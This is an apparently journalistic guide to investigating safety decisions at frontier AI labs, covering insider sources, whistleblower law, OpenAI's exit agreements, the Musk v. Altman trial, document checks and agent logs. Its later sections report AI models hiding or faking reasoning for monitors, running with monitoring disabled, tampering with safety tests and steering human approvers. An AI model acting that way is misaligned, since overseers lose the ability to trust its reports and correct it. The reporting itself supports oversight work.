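The wording of the first message affects who replies. "I'm investigating safety failures at your company" will attract critics, while "I'm trying to work out how the company decided to release this model in May" gives a satisfied engineer less reason to delete it. Everyone on the list should get the same message. People who left for ordinary reasons, such as a university post or a move to another city, are especially useful because they no longer need the company's permission and may have no quarrel with it.

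Some contented insiders will talk to correct a mistake. If a former tester says the company gave her team three days for a test that needed two weeks, a colleague who remembers having nine days may be annoyed enough to reply.

The more people refuse or never answer, the less the interviews can show. Suppose 40 people worked on a release, 12 agree to talk, and nine of those 12 say the tests were rushed. The share of all 40 who think so could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the 28 who didn't talk agree, to 93%, if all of them do. If 32 people had talked and 20 of them had called the tests rushed, the range would be 50% to 70%.

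### What keeps insiders silent

A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to reveal the company's secrets, which restrains contented staff as well as critics. An engineer who thinks a critic is wrong, for example, may be unable to publish the test results that would prove it. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, so it silences only critics and makes former staff as a group look happier with the company than they are.

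Employees at AI companies may also stay quiet to protect their equity, which is often worth far more than their salaries. Bad publicity could reduce its value even if the company never threatens to take it away.

Foreign staff who speak to outsiders can risk much more than citizens do, because losing their job may force them to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled employees, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave.

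Loyalty is harder to see from outside. Many people join a lab because they believe in its goals, and they don't want to hurt friends who still work there. Some also think that criticism would help a worse company. According to Fortune (2026), an insider named Marks said that labs keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. An employee who believes this can be very worried about her company's models and still refuse to say anything that would slow the company down.

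Staff also watch what happens to colleagues who object. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that the company was retaliating. Even if it wasn't, the firing may deter staff who are deciding whether to speak.

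### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement is the clearest case of a lab restricting what insiders could say. Kelsey Piper of Vox described it in May 2024, in a passage that the blogger Willison reproduced. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

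Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Altman apologised on X, writing that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, as Gizmodo reported. Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay "is on me". Vox then obtained company documents that both men had signed.

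The document Altman signed dates from 10 April 2023, according to Business Insider. It is an incorporation paper for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and in Piper's reading it gave the company sweeping power over that equity. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggest Altman did know, which slightly overstates what a signature can show. Chief executives sign long documents they haven't read closely, and "this" in his apology might have meant the threats in the exit paperwork rather than the legal power behind them. The signature makes his statement less believable but doesn't disprove it. A message in which he discussed using the power against departing employees would be much stronger evidence.

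The document is more awkward for Kwon. Hasnain, another blogger, quotes Vox's description of a separation letter with Kwon's signature. The letter explicitly made the threat, telling the departing employee to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", meaning vested equity. Kwon may have signed a standard letter without reading it, but he had been OpenAI's general counsel, and checking such letters is a central part of that job.

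On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism. Some agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee appear to have stayed in force.

OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat alone could silence people. Until that month, a researcher who asked former OpenAI staff about safety and heard few complaints could easily have concluded that few had concerns. Asking them about exit agreements might not have helped, because those who had signed weren't allowed to say they had. Kokotajlo could talk about the terms because he hadn't accepted them.

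An outsider should ask every former employee early on, "Are you free to criticise the company?" A clear yes is useful, but if someone changes the subject, the outsider shouldn't count that person's lack of criticism as approval.

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it centres on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

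- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- freedom to raise such concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The fourth is the most contentious, because a company could reasonably fear that employees would decide for themselves when the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first.

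The signatures also suggest that current employees were more afraid to be named than former ones. Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, and he worked at Google DeepMind. The other four worked at OpenAI.

### Whistleblower protection in December 2026

California and the EU have since passed or extended laws that cover some of these concerns. The US Congress has a bill.

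| Law | Who it protects | What they may report, and to whom | Does it protect going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks, or breaches of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | No |
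| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, inside the company or to an authority | Sometimes, for instance if the authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers, to federal authorities, Congress or the employer | No |

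The Californian act leaves out many of the people on an outsider's list. Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The act probably doesn't cover contractors, or engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law may still protect those engineers, but it covers only reports of illegal conduct, a limit that the signatories of the 2024 letter complained about. The act does require large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel.

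European law covers more people and is the only one of the three that can protect someone who goes public. But it may not be much help to an engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco, and it does not apply in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would give a worker who suffered retaliation their job back and double the lost pay. Senators introduced it on 15 May 2025, with three sponsors from each party, and sent it to committee. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill, recorded no further action by June 2026. A selective list of AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated in August, showed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images, as enacted. The whistleblower bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress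 ends, unless both houses pass it first.

Another proposal could weaken the whistleblower protections that Californian staff already have. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would override state AI laws. Whether California's whistleblower sections would survive depends on the final wording.

Existing federal law gives some insiders limited protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and Anthropic is now listed, as Google's parent company has long been. A safety researcher who believed her company was misleading investors about a model's risks might be able to use the act. She would have to report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, since the act doesn't protect interviews with a journalist.

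A source thinking of going to an outsider should therefore first talk to a lawyer who doesn't work for that outsider. The order in which a source takes steps can affect their legal protection. In the EU, for example, someone who goes public has a better claim to protection if they have already reported to an authority and received no adequate response.

### Contact, consent and identification

The first message should be harmless if a manager sees it, and it should never go to a work address or a company phone. Frontier labs have unusually good reasons to monitor their networks, since thieves and foreign governments want their models. An encrypted app on a personal device is better, and for the most sensitive conversations, a meeting without phones is better still. Outsiders can also publish a secure way to reach them so that nervous people can contact them first.

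Interview records can also put insiders at risk. OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics show that a company may demand to know whom an outsider has spoken to. Interviewers can store names separately from their notes, refer to people by codes, and avoid collecting details they don't need.

When asking for consent, the outsider should agree on attribution with the source and explain who will see the notes, what could go wrong, and how long the source has to change their mind. It is safest to ask again before publication, when both know which facts the outsider wants to use and what else will appear beside them.

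Removing a source's name often isn't enough to protect them. Suppose 60 people tested a model. Nine have since left, three of them in the spring, and one of those three worked on the hacking tests. If an article describes its source as a former employee who worked on hacking tests and left in the spring, anyone with the staff records can identify that person. The outsider may wrongly think the source is safe because ordinary readers can't identify them.

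The information itself can also identify a source. If only five people attended a meeting, an accurate account of it leaves the company with five suspects, and perhaps one if the other four supported the decision. The outsider should ask the source how many people knew each fact, then look for a second person or document that could also have supplied it. Sometimes the only safe choice is to leave out a useful detail.

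### Why dissenting insiders may be wrong

People who take these risks usually believe what they are saying. They can still be mistaken, and some have interests of their own.

A grievance is often a poor reason to dismiss a former employee's account, because the dispute that caused it may be the event the outsider is investigating. It is still the usual objection, and companies raise it quickly. The OpenAI executive fired in January 2026 has reason to think badly of the company whether or not it fired her for her objections. What she wrote about the product before she was fired would be better evidence of her safety concerns than anything she says now.

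Dates also help show whether rivalry could explain a criticism. Fortune (2025) recounts that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, helped found Anthropic, and have criticised OpenAI and Altman since leaving. They gain if customers trust OpenAI less. Murati and Sutskever also run competing companies now, but Fortune cites reporting that Murati told staff in 2023, while she still worked at OpenAI, that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to human-level AI. Her later interest in a competitor can't explain that remark, although she may have had other motives.

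Owning shares can bias insiders in either direction. Someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic may own equity that rises when OpenAI does badly, so an outsider should ask about such holdings. A current employee who criticises her own company is probably risking money, which makes her more believable. But warnings that a model is frighteningly powerful may also impress investors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI could kill everyone, anticipated that suspicion and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger.

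Competitors sometimes supply material directly. According to DIGIT, The New Yorker's 2026 investigation reported that Musk and his associates had conducted and circulated extensive opposition research on Altman. OpenAI's Kwon called the circulated allegations false and, in a letter, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's conduct. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) noted that the letter came weeks before the two sides were due to meet in court, so OpenAI also had an interest in the timing. Musk's spokespeople did not immediately respond to questions about the letter, ArcaMax reported.

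A rival's dossier can contain true facts, but the rival has left out whatever helps the other side. An outsider can use it as a list of leads, look for the original record or witness behind each claim, and discard claims that have neither, along with private matters that have no bearing on a safety decision. If another source repeats a claim from the dossier, the outsider needs to find out whether that person learned it independently or read it there.

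Partial knowledge is probably a more common problem than malice. A tester may know that she reported a serious flaw on Thursday and that the model came out on Monday, and conclude that executives ignored her. She might not know that another team fixed the flaw over the weekend. Asking "What did you see yourself?" after every important claim catches many of these errors.

### The Axios report of November 2026

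All of these problems bear on an Axios report of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Its "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" said that unreleased models at the two companies were becoming so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop.

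This is strong evidence that the debates were taking place. Two dozen people are unlikely to be wrong about that, unless most of them had heard it from the same few colleagues. Neither company disputed that the debates were happening in the replies Mills reported. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

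The report also contains claims that someone could check more closely. Sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, there should be test results with dates and model names, and the staff who ran those tests could say how often it happened. Mills credits only "one researcher" with her most striking quotation, a warning that much smarter models could trick people. This protects the speaker, but readers can't tell which company the researcher knows about, or whether they work at either company.

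The number of sources is almost no guide to how many employees are worried. Suppose the two companies have 10,000 employees between them and all of Mills's sources work there. She would have 24 sources if 240 employees were worried and one in ten of them talked to her, or if 6,000 were worried and one in 250 talked. Outsiders don't know how willing worried staff are to talk, so they can't tell from her article whether those staff are a small minority or a majority. When her sources say that "many" colleagues share a view, they are estimating, and people tend to know colleagues who think as they do.

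Not all of the sources were employees. Mills describes them as people inside and outside the companies, although the headline mentions only employees. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) called them "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees". Its subheading also said that 24 sources had described bosses as out of touch with safety risks, but Mills had attributed this claim to "multiple" employees of frontier AI companies. Anyone who read only the second article would overestimate the strength of the evidence from insiders.

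Other insiders have described the executives differently. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear privately. Marks said similarly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both accounts could be compatible with Mills's if executives are frightened in private but make decisions that look complacent to their staff. Or the sources may know different executives. An outsider could ask each source which executives they had spoken to, about what, and when.

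The companies could show how common the worry is by letting an independent body run an anonymous staff survey and publish the response rate. A signed petition shows only the minimum number of employees who hold a view, and even that number can be too high if some sign without meaning it. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it, days after voting to dismiss him. Many of the others were about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put in doubt. An outsider would have had to talk to them privately to learn how many meant what they signed.

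## Obtaining and reading internal documents

The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 is genuine, but a reader who takes it at face value could badly misjudge what the signatories thought. Minutes, test reports and chat messages also need careful reading. They are still some of the best evidence available, because people wrote them at the time and mostly didn't know which sentences would matter later. But outsiders see only the records that somebody chose to copy, demand or publish.

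### How records get out

| Route | Who chooses the records | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | An insider, often a worried one | Replies, later corrections, and files the insider couldn't open |
| Lawsuit | Lawyers on both sides, then a judge | Legal advice, material unrelated to the claims, and anything nobody requested |
| Official inquiry | Investigators with a particular legal question | The files behind the findings, which may stay confidential |
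| Voluntary release | The company | Records that would hurt it |

Insiders often collect documents to make a case. According to The New Yorker, Sutskever and like-minded colleagues compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary for OpenAI's directors. They photographed some of the material with a phone, apparently so that company devices wouldn't detect the copying. People assembling such a file have no reason to include messages in which Altman was frank with his colleagues.

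Official investigators may see far more than they publish. The attorneys general of California and Delaware looked into OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and neither objected to it. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the resulting documents: press releases, a memorandum of understanding with California and a letter from Delaware. Such documents record how a negotiation ended but usually include little of the evidence behind it.

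Companies also publish legal papers when it suits them. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, which it posted on its website, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Musk had left because the other founders refused to give him control, and that he had never come close to donating the $1 billion he pledged. Both statements may be true, but a pleading is one side's argument, so a reader should look for emails and bank records to check them against. That October, OpenAI asked the judge to rule without a trial, and the public copy of its request had redactions.

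### Checking that a document is genuine

The checks below take a few hours for most documents, and an outsider should do them before relying on a single line.

1. Keep the file exactly as it arrived and work on a copy. Write down who supplied it, when, and how that person got it.
2. Get as close to the original as possible. A screenshot can cut off the message above it, so ask for the whole thread, or for the file with its edit history.
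3. Check details that a forger could easily get wrong, such as job titles on that date, project code names and who was on the mailing list.
4. Compare the document with one from the same team and month that is known to be genuine.
5. Ask someone else who received it. Then ask the company two separate questions: whether the document is genuine, and whether its contents are accurate.

AI systems can now write a convincing memo in any company's house style, and anyone can edit a file's metadata, so confirmation from a second recipient is much better evidence that a document is real than its style or metadata. Asking the company about the document can put the source at risk, because companies sometimes give each recipient a slightly different version to trace leaks. It is safer to describe the contents to the company than to send it the file.

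A lawsuit can do much to authenticate internal documents, because lawyers ask witnesses under oath whether they wrote them. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman. But the copies in circulation may contain alterations or errors. At the end of the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Musk's lawyers had shown Sutskever exhibits with highlighting that wasn't in the originals. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy posted online, seems to list one of his answers under his lawyer's name. The version filed with the court is safer to quote.

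### Reading a genuine document

A genuine document can still be mistaken or written to persuade. The reader needs to know who wrote it, for whom, when and why, and which documents from the same series are missing.

How much a message proves can depend on the sender's job at the time. Kwon's Slack reply about GPT-4 Turbo is strong evidence only if he was running the legal department when he wrote it. The New Yorker describes him as general counsel, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon held that job, Sutskever testified that he did not remember Kwon's title. If Kwon had already moved to another job, someone else in the legal department might have cleared the model without his knowing. A dated staff announcement could show which job he held when he replied.

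A private note Brockman wrote in 2017 shows why a document's intended audience matters. That September, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who later joined OpenAI's board, emailed Musk that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in the note that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if the company became a b-corp (a for-profit with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes both documents from the judge's ruling, along with a comment from Musk's lawyer that the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of knowingly false assurances.

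Brockman had nobody to impress in his private note, so it is better evidence of his thinking than Zilis's email summarizing his position for a donor. But people also use private notes to try out ideas they later reject. Brockman also wrote in the note that he didn't want to say they were committed. With that sentence included, he could have been planning to deceive a donor or trying to avoid a false promise. The New Yorker replaced the sentence with an ellipsis when it quoted the note. An outsider who sees an ellipsis in a quotation should try to find the full text.

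A writer's purpose can slant more ordinary documents too. A safety team asking for more staff has a reason to emphasise a danger, while a product team asking for permission to launch has a reason to play it down. Sutskever wrote his memo after directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and by then he already thought they should dismiss Altman.

The reader should list the documents that ought to exist and mark the missing ones. Someone who has a committee's minutes for January, February and April should ask about March before writing that the committee never discussed a risk. Sutskever's memo about Altman was 52 pages, but The New Yorker described a collection of about 70 pages. A second memo, about Brockman, may account for the difference. Musk's lawyer complained at the deposition that he had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had known about the memo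 and "didn't ask for it".

A missing record is evidence only if somebody would normally have made one. A lack of minutes for the week of a disputed release is suspicious if the safety committee otherwise kept minutes of every meeting for two years, but not if it never kept them.

### What Musk v. Altman made public

*Musk v. Altman* has made more of a frontier lab's internal records public than any leak has. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. By then he also owned xAI, a competitor. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*, his complaint originally contained 26 claims, but after he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, only breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained. The trial therefore dealt with safety only where it was relevant to whether OpenAI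 had kept to its mission.

The court made the evidence unusually easy to follow. Its *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. The court's notice, *Musk v. Altman trial*, announced live audio from 4 May, a week after proceedings began. The records included emails, text messages, Slack screenshots, private notes and Sutskever's memo. But most of the new information about safety reviews and oversight came from witnesses.

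Earlier accounts of the India episode disagreed about which product was involved and whether Microsoft had tested or released it. Testimony from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, helped to clear this up. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported her testimony that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The accounts may have differed because people might easily call a chatbot inside Bing an early ChatGPT, and call a limited launch a test. Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to have a process that it followed reliably. Microsoft's deployment records would be better evidence of the dates.

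Other witnesses described what the directors had known. Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account needs support from emails or minutes. McCauley testified in a recorded deposition that directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. Toner said the board dismissed Altman for several reasons, including concerns about his honesty and his resistance to its oversight, according to Fortune.

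Cross-examination and full depositions also brought out testimony that helped Altman. Murati said he had been deceptive at times, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. Campbell conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, but they can still forget, and their lawyers can stop them from answering. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much his stake in OpenAI was worth, but he said that he still held the stake, that its value had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. A reader would want to know this before deciding how far to trust him.

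### What the court kept out, and what reporters got wrong

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers excluded a lot of material that outsiders would find useful. In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, she ruled that a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's dismissal was hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that its contents are true. Musk's lawyers could still question Toner about an Economist article, because she and McCauley had written it. The judge also excluded a former executive's posts of 17 May 2024 about why he had left OpenAI. The date and description fit the posts in which Leike complained about a shortage of computing power.

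None of these rulings means the excluded material is false. Musk's lawyers had said they didn't want to use the posts to prove that the posts' contents were true, and the judge found them irrelevant to the other purpose Musk gave. Researchers and journalists don't have to follow the rules of evidence, so they can use an inadmissible article as a lead to the people and records behind it.

The expert testimony was of limited use for checking safety claims. The judge allowed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, to testify about AI's power, its risks and the incentives of the companies building it, but he had offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and said that no board could accept such conduct. But Murati had testified that she made sure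 the model went through the review. Schizer's answer was about a hypothetical case, and a reporter who quoted it without the assumption would wrongly imply that the model was released without a review.

Daily press reports introduce errors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered Schizer's evidence carefully but wrote that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would be disbanded, when OpenAI had already disbanded it that May. Campbell may have misspoken, or the reporter may have merged two answers, and only the transcript can show which.

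### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

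Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. OpenAI argued that the period had run out, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the company set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft invested in 2023. The jurors sided with OpenAI on the timing.

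They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not address OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. Even a verdict on the merits need not have settled whether a safety board reviewed a particular model, because neither remaining claim depended on that.

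The jury therefore did not clear OpenAI's safety record, and the trial did not prove that Altman had lied about safety reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that the judge said during the trial that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. But their finding was about a deadline, so it shows little about whom they believed on anything else. Outsiders have to weigh the exhibits and testimony themselves.

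### Holden Karnofsky's vote

Minutes are a summary written after the meeting, often with a lawyer's advice, so they may not be accurate even though a board normally approves them. The New Yorker reported a dispute over one set of OpenAI's minutes. When the company created its for-profit arm, Karnofsky, then a director, objected that the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit and, according to notes from the time, voted against it. An attorney for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent.

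OpenAI disputes this. It gave the magazine the minutes and said several employees remembered Karnofsky abstaining. The minutes can't settle the matter, because the accusation is that they are wrong. The employees' memories are weak evidence after so many years, particularly if any of them had since read the minutes.

The notes have a weakness too, because The New Yorker did not say who took them. It drew on more than 200 pages of documents related to Dario Amodei, who is Karnofsky's brother-in-law and now runs a competitor of OpenAI. If the notes are Amodei's, the reader needs to know whether he was present for the vote or heard about it afterwards.

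The conflict could have an innocent explanation. Karnofsky might have said he would vote no and then agreed to abstain, and the note-taker might have recorded his first position while the minutes recorded his second. Dated drafts of the minutes would show whether anyone changed "against" to "abstained", and the lawyer's emails might show why. The minutes of the next meeting should record who approved the final version. If Karnofsky was there and raised no objection, OpenAI's account would be more likely. The most obvious step is to ask him what happened and what he wrote to anyone that week.

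### The WilmerHale review

Sometimes the record an outsider most wants was never made. When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, the departing directors insisted on an independent inquiry into the allegations against him. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it, and OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company announced that Altman would stay. It published a statement of about 800 words that acknowledged a "breakdown in trust", but it did not publish a report.

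People involved told The New Yorker that there was no report to publish. WilmerHale had briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly on the advice of the two directors' personal lawyers. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design seemed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators had at first failed to contact important figures, and one employee thought the aim was to acquit Altman.

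The review's defenders reject this. Some of the lawyers involved called it "an independent, careful, comprehensive review that followed the facts wherever they led". Taylor described it as thorough and independent, and said the oral briefings made a formal written report unnecessary. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the investigators had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

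Outsiders cannot check the reasoning in an oral briefing, though it can be accurate and companies have legitimate reasons to avoid creating a document that opponents could demand in court. Accounts also conflict over who received the briefing. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined later had received it, but a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

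OpenAI has cited the review's conclusions in public, including in its 2024 reply to Toner's accusations, but it could not cite them in court. The judge let witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation, because testing that claim would have required a second trial within the first. Outsiders should be similarly cautious and treat the conclusions as OpenAI's own.

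Outsiders can still look for related records. The judge excluded exhibits that included the resolutions prepared for the board, so at least some of the process was written down. The firm's engagement letter would show what OpenAI had asked it to investigate, and a dated list of interviewees would show whom it had missed. OpenAI could release both without revealing what anyone said.

### The Challenger archive

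Having too few documents can be as misleading as having none. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. A presidential commission found that NASA had known about damage to the seals for years. The night before the launch, managers at the rocket's manufacturer had overruled their engineers, who argued against flying in the cold. Many people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly broken safety rules.

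When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she expected to find that NASA managers had broken safety rules. One of the most damaging facts was that a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint", a formal order not to fly until someone had dealt with the seal problem. Vaughan went through the commission's archive, which held more than 120,000 pages of NASA documents as well as transcripts of interviews with people who had never testified in public. She found that NASA's rules provided for such waivers, though they look like violations to most readers. Managers issued them after a formal review, and did so for other parts of the shuttle too.

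The archive also let Vaughan follow the decisions in order. When engineers first found damaged seals, they analysed the damage, decided it was within a safe margin and wrote down why. The next time, the damage was somewhat worse, and they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers and engineers mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, but their decisions still led to disaster.

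Vaughan's conclusion is about what people knew and which rules they followed. It doesn't mean that launching was a good decision. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against the launch, continued to blame the managers. But if she is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the accident.

Outsiders could easily make the same mistake with a frontier lab. Suppose someone leaks a form in which an executive waives a required test before a release. The form might be evidence of recklessness, or the lab might grant 50 such waivers a year under a written procedure. To find out, the outsider needs the procedure and the other waivers. It would be worse than a broken rule if all 50 waivers followed the procedure but each allowed slightly more risk than the last.

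Vaughan could do this work only because an officially backed commission had collected the files and the National Archives kept them. A leaker can rarely supply a complete series of files like this.

### Decisions that AI agents make

AI agents write a growing share of the records at frontier labs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how labs are passing AI research to agents in three stages: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. The first stage is nearly complete. At Anthropic, agents led 26% of research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to public sources, people still make the important go-ahead decisions, such as approving a release, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating those soon.

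An agent's log can record every command with the time it ran, so an outsider doesn't have to rely on people's memories, which are usually less exact. OpenAI could report, for example, that in one incident its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

But people read very few of the logs. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people see at most about 0.0001% of the activity on the company's most-used internal platform. Their analysis relies on figures that the companies chose to publish, and each company uses its own measures.

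The questions to ask about a memo also apply to a log. The text a human reviewer sees may be another AI system's summary, so an outsider should ask for the original transcript. An agent that knows a monitor will read its reasoning may tailor it to the monitor. Logs may also be missing where they are needed most, because OpenAI's agents have launched some work with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to turn monitoring off. Logs that show no problems are weak evidence until the company has shown that they cover everything the agents did.

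A random sample of transcripts would probably miss anything rare. If one transcript in 100,000 showed an agent tampering with a safety test, a sample of 1,000 would miss it about 99% of the time. To check a particular decision, it is better to start from the approval and work backwards through the test results and instructions that led to it.

A human signature may also be weaker evidence of human judgment than it used to be. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. They want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, and to report every case in which an agent made one anyway. They also suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the approval queue and publishing how many the human approvers reject.

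An outsider investigating a single release could ask for the agent's recommendation, the files the executive opened before approving it, and the times when she received and approved it. If she approved a 60-page proposal 40 seconds after it arrived, the agent in effect made the decision.

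## Using outside tests and third-party assessors

Outsiders who can't get a lab's approval records can still examine its products. Anyone with an account can test a released model. With the lab's consent, a few organisations also test unreleased models, read internal documents and interview staff.

### Testing a released model

Public tests are most useful for refuting claims that a model can't do something. If a lab says its model can't help a beginner break into a website, one documented success proves the lab wrong. Failed attempts are weaker evidence that the lab is right. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. But a 1% success rate over a million attempts would still mean 10,000 successes, and more skilled testers might find methods the first ones missed.

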